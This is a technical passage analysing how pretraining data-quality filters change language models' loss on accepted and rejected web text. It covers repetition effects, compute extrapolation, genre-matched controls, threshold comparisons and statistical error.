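To estimate how common false statements are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for keywords from MMLU questions and had a language model classify the matches. An average of 2.80 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 refuted it for medical genetics, compared with 5.89 and 0.00 for world religions. If the medical documents had equal weight, P would be 0.92, and even a perfect filter would gain only 0.08 nats on the answer. They checked only a few subjects with rare keywords, so conspiracy theories on popular subjects could be a larger problem.

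### Repetition as another explanation

The filtered models had much less text to learn from. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the 670 million tokens, about 14 million, so the model trained on them made 48 passes over that text while the model trained on the whole pool made one. The result may therefore reflect a shortage of accepted text more than the value of rejected text.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition costs by training more than 400 models, mostly on parts of C4. In their largest comparison, a model of 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still cites four epochs as close to lossless. With more repetition, the returns fall off. Muennighoff and colleagues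 describe this with a formula for the number of new tokens that would be equally useful:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimate at about 15. The effective total cannot exceed about 16 times U, however long training lasts. The next table applies the formula to the smallest pool, so its values are calculated rather than measured.

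| Training text | Distinct tokens, millions | Epochs in 670 million training tokens | Effective tokens, millions | Upper limit, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 670 | 1 | 670 | 10,700 |
| English-language filter | 189 | 3.5 | 630 | 3,000 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 87 | 7.7 | 560 | 1,400 |
| Full DataComp-LM pipeline | 14 | 48 | 220 | 230 |

The DataComp-LM version can never provide more than about a third of what the pool provides in one pass, so its worse result is very weak evidence about the quality of its text. Mohri and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DataComp-LM text, which is more than the RefinedWeb version contains. The pool still did better, given a large enough model and enough training, but it also still had nearly seven times as much distinct text.

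The RefinedWeb result is harder to explain by repetition alone. By the formula, repeating 87 million tokens could be worth up to 1.4 billion new ones, yet a model with 1 billion parameters does better after about one pass through the pool. Either the rejected pages are surprisingly useful for predicting clean text, or repetition helps such a large model less than the formula implies. The second explanation is very plausible, because a model with more than ten parameters per training token can easily memorize the text, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that the limit on useful repetition varies with model size and tokens per parameter.

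The benefit of shuffled text also suggests that memorization matters. Shuffled documents contain no grammar, so they may have helped mainly by keeping the model from memorizing the rest of the training text, though they do show which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues leave open whether low-quality text helps through its content or by limiting memorization. Training a model on the accepted text plus shuffled copies of it could test this. If that model performed as well as the unfiltered one, the unfiltered model's advantage would not be due to the content of the rejected pages.

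### Filtering under different compute budgets

Earlier work on models that match images with captions found a similar reversal. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps the 10% whose captions best fit the images. When training ran for 128 million samples, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million samples, the unfiltered data did better. By then, training on the filtered data had used each pair more than 30 times.

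Goyal and colleagues attribute this to data losing value each time it is repeated. In their fitted curves, the best tenth of the data was less useful after its fourth pass than a much lower-scoring tenth was on its first. They conclude that developers should loosen a filter as the training budget grows. With one scoring method, keeping the top 10% was best for 32 million training samples and keeping the top 30% was best for 640 million. The exact point at which a looser filter becomes better may not carry over to text, because the models in this study learn by comparing each pair with others, so the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of pairs.

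A later experiment with language models seems at first to contradict Mohri and colleagues. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared DataComp-LM's filtered corpus with the RefinedWeb text from which its classifier had selected the top 10%. At several training budgets, training for ten epochs on the filtered corpus gave better benchmark scores than training for one epoch on the larger RefinedWeb text.

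This required stronger weight decay. Models with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens, scored 0.489 with ten epochs and the standard weight decay, compared with 0.550 for a single epoch of fresh text from the same filtered corpus. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-epoch score to 0.523. Fang and colleagues suggest increasing the weight decay with roughly the square root of the number of epochs.

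The two results are compatible because the studies differed in how scarce filtered text was relative to model size. Fang and colleagues' filtered corpus still had about 25 billion distinct tokens in the ten-epoch run, or two per parameter. The RefinedWeb version of Mohri and colleagues' smallest pool had fewer than 0.1 per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters. Fang and colleagues also trained on the larger corpus for only one epoch, while Mohri and colleagues let the pool repeat. When text is much scarcer than compute, Fang and colleagues expect a few epochs of the looser selection to beat many epochs of the strict one. Their baseline had already been filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, so they did not test raw web text.

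Repetition may not be the only reason to filter less at scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The best share of documents to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training compute) to 30% at 10²³ FLOP, even though no model went through its data more than once. However, the largest models in that study used only about 10²² FLOP, so the 30% figure is an extrapolation. Nait Saada and colleagues suspect this explains why their experiments showed no clear trend.

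### Extrapolating to all of Common Crawl

DataComp-LM's full pool contains 240 trillion tokens. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of it would start to beat training on the RefinedWeb version at about 10³⁰ FLOP. They put the largest current training runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

The estimate comes from two extrapolations, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four epochs. Each assumption gives one crossing point per model size, with a pool size and an amount of compute. A straight line through these points on logarithmic axes is extended to a pool of 240 trillion tokens. Both lines fit with R² above 0.99 and reach about 10³⁰ FLOP at that pool size.

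The two methods agree on the compute but differ tenfold on the size of the model, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. At 10³⁰ FLOP, four epochs implies a model of about 170 trillion parameters, while 600 tokens per parameter implies about 17 trillion parameters and more than 40 epochs.

The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest pool tested had 10 billion tokens, 1/24,000 of the full pool. For that pool and a model of 1 billion parameters, the crossing point was about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a billionth of the estimate. The experiments used only five model sizes, so each line is fitted to at most five points, some of which Mohri and colleagues interpolated or extrapolated. A close fit to so few points is weak evidence that the line stays straight over another nine orders of magnitude.

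Duplicates add to the uncertainty, because a large pool contains proportionally more of them than a small random sample. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DataComp-LM's filtered corpus and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. Four epochs of the full pool would repeat many pages far more than four times. The RefinedWeb version would have the same problem, so it isn't clear whether duplicates would favour it or the full pool. Mohri and colleagues also note that their pool dates from before 2023 and probably contains little AI-generated text, unlike newer crawls.

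The estimate is most useful as a sign that filtering will remain worthwhile for ordinary training runs for some time. It covers only one filter and only the loss on clean text.

### The loss on removed text at larger scale

The best evidence on how scale changes the effect for text that a filter removes comes from the medical filter that Rathi and Radford tested. They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. The slowdown is 30 if an unfiltered model needs a thirtieth of the filtered model's compute to reach the same loss on medical articles.

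The slowdown grew with model size. For the largest models, it was about 30-fold when the filter removed whole documents and over 7,000-fold when it replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder. The filtered models improved on medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. If ten times as much compute lowered the loss by 0.2 nats per token, these slowdowns would correspond to differences in loss of about 0.3 and 0.8 nats per token.

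A medical filter is unusually likely to show an effect that grows with model size. Medicine has a large vocabulary and many facts that other text rarely mentions, so larger unfiltered models learn more from medical documents than smaller ones do, and filtered models can't make up the difference from other text. The pages a quality filter rejects probably have more in common with the pages it accepts. A larger filtered model may therefore learn enough about their subjects and wording from accepted text to close some of the gap. If the rejected pages are spam or garbled text, a larger unfiltered model may also have little more to learn from them.

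Rathi and Radford's models also had as much training text as their size called for, so repetition can't explain the growing slowdown. But in Mohri and colleagues' experiments, a filtered model could do worse on all kinds of text because it has memorized a small corpus. Scoring their trained models separately on the held-out pages from the pool that each filter keeps and those it discards would show whether the contrast grows or shrinks from 15 million to 7 billion parameters.

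## Separating the filter's effect from a difference in the kind of text

A filter that accepts science articles more often than product pages changes the mix of genres in a corpus as well as its quality, and either change can raise a model's loss on rejected text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) came closest to separating the two effects. Judging by its figures, genre accounted for about a third of the rise in loss from one quality classifier and about a fifth of the rise from another. The experiments in the table did not separate them.

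| Experiment | Losses measured | Held fixed | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues (toxicity filters) | Both models, on accepted text and the most toxic rejected text | Model size, training steps, test documents | The filter raised the loss on toxic text, but dialect and genre may contribute |
| Xu and colleagues (detoxified GPT-2) | One model before and after, on tweets | Starting model, test tweets | Detoxifying harms predictions of some dialects more than others |
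| Rathi and Radford (medical filter) | Both models, on medical and other articles | Model size, test articles | Removing a topic does more harm at larger scale |
| Vinagre and colleagues (Portuguese web) | Four existing models, on the filters' output and worst discards | Test documents | Raw gaps only |
| Magnusson and colleagues (six corpora) | Six models, on 546 kinds of text | Model design, tokenizer, training tokens, test texts | Some corpora leave a model very bad at some kinds of text, for whatever reason |
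| Ankner and colleagues, *QuRating* (pruning) | Both models, on accepted and rejected text mixed together | Model size, training tokens, test documents | A lower limit for the rise on rejected text |
| Nait Saada and colleagues (quality classifier) | Filters of varying strictness, on ten bands of the reference set | Model size, training tokens, test documents | Stricter filtering raises the loss on low-scoring reference text |
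| Mohri and colleagues (scale) | Both models, on clean text | Raw pool, model size | Whether filtering helps a model predict clean text |

### What the filter contrast removes and what it leaves

The filter contrast removes the effect of intrinsic difficulty, because both models are scored on the same documents. It also removes most of the direct effect of length and formatting on the scores, since a short page gives both models equally little context.

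The contrast doesn't remove the effect of missing genres. If a filter discards most product pages, the filtered model gets less practice with them, and its loss on rejected product pages rises even if quality plays no part. Length and formatting can have the same effect if the filtered corpus contains few short pages or few lists. The contrast also includes any harm from training on less text or repeating it more often. Near-copies of rejected test documents in the training data make the contrast too large.

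The contrast also depends on an assumption that economists call parallel trends. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of calculation in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to measure how much training on a passage improves a model's prediction of it. Because nobody can observe the same model without that training, they measured how much the model's log-probability for a batch of text changed between the last checkpoint before training on it and a later checkpoint. They then subtracted the change over the same period on text outside the training data. The method works if the log-probabilities of both sets of text would have changed equally without training on the batch.

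The equivalent assumption for the filter contrast is that both models would have the same raw gap if the filter did not affect what they learned about either kind of text. A general difference in ability can break this assumption. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, the smaller of the two unfiltered models had a raw gap 0.04 nats wider than the larger one's. An experimenter can estimate this error by measuring the raw gap of a deliberately weakened unfiltered model, such as a smaller one or an earlier checkpoint.

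### A random subset of equal size

Suppose a filter keeps 10 billion of 100 billion tokens. To measure the effect of having less text, the experimenter draws random documents from the unfiltered corpus until they add up to 10 billion tokens. A third model trains on this subset for as many steps as the model trained on the filtered text, so both see their text the same number of times.

A model trained on a random subset the same size as the filtered corpus differs from the full-corpus model only in the amount of training text, and from the filtered model only in how that text was chosen. If the training runs are too short for any model to repeat its data, a random subset is equivalent to the full corpus, so the extra model is unnecessary.

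The random subset contains only about a tenth of the accepted documents, while the filtered model trains on all of them. A lower loss for the filtered model on accepted text therefore doesn't show that rejected text is harmful. Comparing against the random subset also can't separate genre from quality, because the subset has the same mixture of genres as the full corpus.

### A random subset with matching genres

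To separate genre from quality, the experimenter needs a model trained on the same genres as the filtered model but without the filter's preference for certain documents within each genre. This takes four steps:

1. Label every document in the unfiltered corpus by topic, format and length.
2. Calculate what share of the filtered corpus's tokens belongs to each combination of labels.
3. Draw random documents from the unfiltered corpus, regardless of their scores, until the selection has the same shares and the same total size.
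4. Train a model on this selection with the same settings as the filtered model.

The unfiltered corpus always has enough documents for this, because it includes the accepted documents in each combination. The genre-matched model is trained on as many product pages as the filtered model, but they are typical product pages rather than the ones the filter accepts.

Wettig and colleagues did this for topic and format, but not for length. They started with 200 billion tokens of web text that had gone through RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication. They then used small classifiers to sort the pages into 24 topics, such as health and travel, and 24 formats, such as tutorials and news articles.

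They then selected the 30 billion tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored highest, and another 30 billion that DataComp-LM's scored highest. For each selection, they also drew random documents with matching topics, formats or both. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each of these datasets and measured its perplexity on held-out text from the 200-billion-token corpus. The changes in loss in the table are calculated from these perplexities.

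| Training text | FineWeb-Edu: perplexity | Change in loss | DataComp-LM: perplexity | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 12.1 | – | 12.1 | – |
| Random, matching topics | 12.6 | +0.04 | 12.2 | +0.01 |
| Random, matching formats | 12.3 | +0.02 | 12.2 | +0.01 |
| Random, matching both | 12.9 | +0.06 | 12.5 | +0.03 |
| Highest classifier scores | 14.7 | +0.19 | 14.0 | +0.15 |

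Matching both topic and format reproduces 33% of the rise in loss from the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 22% of the rise from the DataComp-LM classifier. The remaining 0.13 and 0.11 nats, respectively, come from which documents the classifiers choose within each genre. Wettig and colleagues also conclude that selecting individual documents changes the training distribution far more than rebalancing genres does.

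Genre alone reproduced 84% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's average gain on nine benchmarks, although most of the rise in loss with that classifier came from selection within genres. For the DataComp-LM classifier, genre alone reproduced only 35% of the average benchmark gain.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier raised the share of science and technology text from 4.1% to 15.8% and cut product pages from 11.5% to 4.1%. Other filters may change the mix of topics very little. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that the mix in its web corpus stayed almost the same through quality filtering and deduplication. For such a filter, matching rejected and accepted text by topic would make little difference, though the filter could still change the mix of formats.

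These losses were measured on a mixture of accepted and rejected text. Each selection is about 15% of the corpus, so about 85% of the test text is rejected. If the loss on accepted text stayed the same, the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised the loss on rejected text by about 0.23 nats, including 0.08 from genre. Scoring accepted and rejected documents separately would measure this increase directly, without further training.

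### Problems with matching

Errors in the topic and format labels make the part of the difference due to genre look too small. On pages that a large language model labeled with high confidence, Wettig and colleagues' classifiers matched its label 93.5% of the time for topics and 91.8% for formats, but only 80.5% for the hardest format. The categories are also broad. Mathematics and environmental science share a topic, so a filter that kept more of one than the other would seem to be selecting for quality.

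Automatic clustering would avoid the need to define categories, but it can miss differences in format. When Wettig and colleagues clustered documents by their embeddings, the clusters followed topic much more closely than format, and using 576 clusters instead of 24 hardly changed this.

Matching on too many features can also remove the effect the experimenter wants to measure. One of the 24 formats is "Spam / Ads". If a filter removes spam and the model's loss on spam rises as a result, an experimenter who matches on format would attribute that rise to genre. Matching on length would likewise remove most of the effect of a rule against short documents. The experimenter should decide in advance which features define the kind of text and which ones the filter is meant to select on.

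Research on membership inference shows why the match is worth checking. A membership inference test is meant to determine whether a model was trained on a particular document, often by checking whether the model's loss on that document is unusually low. To evaluate such tests, researchers need documents from inside and outside the training data. They have often used newer documents for the second group, so the groups also differ in date.

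*SoK* (2024) tested six collections of this kind with a classifier that only counted words and had no access to a language model, and found strong differences between the two groups in every collection. Tests that seemed to detect training data may therefore have detected a difference in the text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) warns against introducing such differences by accident, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) includes a deliberately mismatched collection to measure how much they affect the tests.

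A word-counting classifier should easily distinguish accepted from rejected text, since the filter selects on the text itself. It is more useful for checking how well the genre-matched corpus matches the filtered one. If the words that best distinguish these two corpora are the names of particular subjects, the topic categories are too broad. Corpora that pass this check may still match poorly, because *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that groups can look alike on average but differ in their outliers. A few outliers can greatly change an average loss, as the C4 model's failure on LaTeX showed.

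### An example with three models

The following invented example adds a genre-matched model to the example from the first section. All three models train on the same number of tokens without repeating any.

| Model | Loss on accepted text (A) | Loss on rejected text (R) | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2.80 | 3.40 | 0.60 |
| Genre-matched | 2.77 | 3.48 | 0.71 |
| Filtered | 2.75 | 3.65 | 0.90 |

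Filtering raised the loss on rejected text by 0.25 nats per token. The genre-matched model splits this rise into two parts:

genre part = 3.48 − 3.40 = 0.08

part due to the filter's own criterion = 3.65 − 3.48 = 0.17

The filter contrast of 0.30 splits in the same way, into 0.11 from genre (0.71 − 0.60) and 0.19 from the filter's criterion (0.90 − 0.71).

The split depends on which change is made first. The experimenter could instead start by applying the filter within each genre, keeping the original mixture of genres. If a model trained on that text had a loss of 3.60 on rejected text, the filter's criterion would account for 0.20 nats and the change in genres for 0.05. Training both intermediate models would show how much the order matters.

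Wettig and colleagues' results suggest that the mix of text can matter a lot. They also trained models on a mixture of topics and formats chosen to improve two benchmarks. Within this mixture, selecting documents with the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised perplexity from 12.6 to 13.8, a loss increase of 0.09 nats, compared with 0.13 nats within the classifier's own mixture.

### Comparing documents within the same genre

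An experimenter who can't do another training run can match the test documents instead. The experimenter sorts the held-out documents into strata (groups with the same topic, format and range of lengths) and calculates the filter contrast within each stratum. In the average of these contrasts, each stratum should have the same weight for accepted text as for rejected text.

If filtering removed most product pages, the filtered model may have higher loss on both accepted and rejected product pages. Subtracting the rise in loss on accepted product pages from the rise on rejected ones removes the shared part and leaves the additional rise on rejected pages.

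*Olmo 3* (2025) sorted web text into 24 topics and discarded the lowest-scoring 40% within each one, so no topic is much more common among the rejected documents than among the accepted ones. This makes it easy to match the two sets by topic. *Olmo 3* also repeated high-scoring documents up to seven times, so a comparison with an unfiltered model would need to control for repetition too.

Comparing documents within strata doesn't work where a filter rejects nearly everything, because there are few or no accepted documents to compare. Strata also quickly become too small. Twenty-four topics, 24 formats and five ranges of length make 2,880 strata, so a sample of 20,000 rejected documents would average about seven per stratum. Broader strata contain more documents, but the rejected and accepted documents in them are less closely matched.

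### Comparing documents near the threshold

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. If a filter accepts scores of 0.50 or more, documents that score 0.49 and 0.51 should have similar genres, lengths and difficulty. A jump in the loss at 0.50 is therefore probably due to the cutoff.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study tokenizers. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by adding one string at a time, in a fixed order, until they reach a preset size such as 32,000. A string just inside the limit becomes a single token, while one just outside it remains split into two tokens.

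Lesci and colleagues plotted the log-probability a model gave each string against the string's position in this order, then fitted a line to about 5,000 strings around the cutoff, allowing it to jump there. In a model with 57 million parameters, being a single token raised a string's log-probability by 2.88 nats, making it about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat. The estimates were unstable with fewer than 500 strings and became stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

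One could take held-out documents with scores near the filter's cutoff and subtract the unfiltered model's loss on each document from the filtered model's. Fitting a line to these differences on each side of the cutoff would show whether they jump there. A brief search of preprints found no study that applied this method to a corpus filter, though one may exist.

For held-out documents, the jump at the cutoff should usually be close to zero, even if the filter does great harm. Neither model trained on these documents, so their scores had no effect on training. A page that scores 0.49 also resembles many accepted pages that score 0.51, and the filtered model can learn from those. Harm from the filter should instead appear as a slope, where the difference between the models grows as scores fall further below the cutoff. Tokenizers are different because the cutoff changes which tokens the model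 receives for a given string.

A threshold comparison is therefore better as a check for contamination than as a measure of the filter's effect. If near-copies of the test documents remain in the corpus, only the unfiltered model was trained on those below the cutoff, which would produce a jump there. The filter can also cause a real jump when its rule depends on a feature the model can detect exactly. For example, a model trained on C4 could learn that documents don't end after four sentences, so its loss on the end-of-document marker may fall suddenly between four and five sentences.

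Some filters make it difficult to compare documents near the cutoff. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters affect web pages, reports that two language filters give many pages the same score, and that most language filters give mainly very high or very low scores. Few documents are then close to the cutoff. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only documents above the median on each of three scores. An experimenter could use the lowest of a document's three percentile ranks as its single score.

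The cutoff should also not depend on the outcome. *FineWeb2* compared several ways of setting cutoffs by training models on the filtered text. This is unlikely to matter unless the chosen cutoff happens to be where the loss jumps. Even a valid estimate applies only to documents near the cutoff, so it can't show how well the model predicts spam far below the cutoff.

### Loss by position and recovery after training

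Measuring the loss by position helps separate the expectation part from the coverage part. The experimenter takes documents of at least 1,000 tokens, subtracts the unfiltered model's loss from the filtered model's at each token, and averages the differences over ranges such as the first 20 tokens, the next 80 and the rest. Every range must include the same documents. Otherwise, short documents would drop out of the later ranges, and a difference between short and long documents could look like an effect of position.

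This measurement can't separate the effect of genre from the effect of the filter's criterion, because training on too little text of that genre, or too little text of the kind the filter rejects, could raise the loss throughout a document. Comparing the filtered model with the genre-matched model instead of the unfiltered one would first remove most of the effect of genre.

A recovery test measures how quickly the filtered model catches up with the unfiltered model when it trains on rejected text. The experimenter continues training both models on the same rejected documents, with the same learning rate, and regularly measures their losses on other rejected documents. Both models need the extra training because the unfiltered model may improve too.

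Suppose the difference in loss between the models falls from 0.25 to 0.10 nats after a million tokens, but takes another billion to disappear. The quick improvement probably comes from formats and tokens to which the filtered model had learned to give low probability. The slow improvement suggests that it also had not learned the contents of the text.

A quick recovery doesn't prove that the model had already learned the contents, since a model can learn a common template from a few examples. The speed also depends on the learning rate and the optimizer, so it can't be interpreted on its own. Comparing it with the genre-matched model's recovery speed would be more informative.

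The test documents must differ from those used for the extra training. In their memorization study, Lesci and colleagues found that models predicted every batch better immediately after training on it, but that much of this advantage later disappeared. Testing on the training documents would therefore exaggerate the recovery.

### Estimating q(R) by sampling

The expectation part depends on q(R), the probability that a model gives to rejected documents as a whole. Estimating it by sampling takes four steps:

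1. Start each document from the marker that begins a new text, with no prompt.
2. Choose each token at random according to the model's own probabilities, without excluding unlikely tokens, until the model produces the end-of-document marker.
3. Run the filter on the finished documents exactly as on web pages.
4. Divide the number of rejected documents by the total.

If the filter rejects 8,800 of 10,000 documents from the unfiltered model and 400 of 10,000 from the filtered model, the expectation part is

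ln(0.88/0.04) = 3.1 nats per document

For documents of 1,000 tokens, this is about 0.003 nats per token, or roughly 1% of a rise of 0.25.

If the filter rejects none of the 10,000 documents from the filtered model, q(R) is below about 3/10,000 with 95% confidence, so the expectation part is at least ln(0.88/0.0003), or about 8 nats. Finding out how much larger it is would require more samples.

Sampling can't measure the coverage part. Generated documents may also fail the filter for different reasons than web pages do, for example because a small model's long texts become incoherent. The estimate of q(R) is still correct in that case, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to generate text like real spam. Counting the reasons for rejection, or reading some of the rejected documents, would show whether this is happening.

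### Statistical error

Both models score the same documents, so the experimenter should subtract their losses document by document before averaging. Suppose that the loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.6 nats, but the difference between the two models varies with a standard deviation of only 0.15. With 1,000 documents, the standard error of the average difference is

0.15/√1,000 = 0.005 nats

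The filter contrast is the average difference on rejected text minus the average difference on accepted text. If both averages have a standard error of 0.005, the contrast has a standard error of about 0.007. Treating the two sets of scores behind an average difference as independent would give that average a standard error of 0.027 instead of 0.005.

This calculation assumes that documents are independent, but pages from the same website share templates, subjects and writers. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues used, 18,500 websites had more than 1,000 pages each. If a sample has m pages from every website and their differences have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

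√[1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With ten pages per website and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. When websites contribute different numbers of pages, the experimenter can repeatedly draw whole websites at random, with replacement, and see how much the contrast varies.

If the held-out pages come from websites that are also in the training data, the unfiltered model may predict rejected pages better because it has learned a site's template from other rejected pages. Holding out whole websites removes this advantage, so the experiment measures the filter's effect on unfamiliar sites.

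More documents can't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose three pairs of models, each with different initial weights and a different order of training data, give contrasts of 0.27, 0.31 and 0.32. The average is 0.30, but with only three pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.37. With errors of the same size, the interval for a genre part of 0.08 would run from about 0.01 to 0.15, which excludes zero but is too wide to show whether genre matters much.

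Comparing a single pair of models can show how those two models differ, but a claim about the filter in general needs several training runs. Lesci and colleagues similarly distinguish what one model memorized from what a type of model memorizes on average over many runs. One run at the scale of *Organize the Web* took 183 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, so three runs each of the unfiltered, genre-matched and filtered models would take about 1,650.
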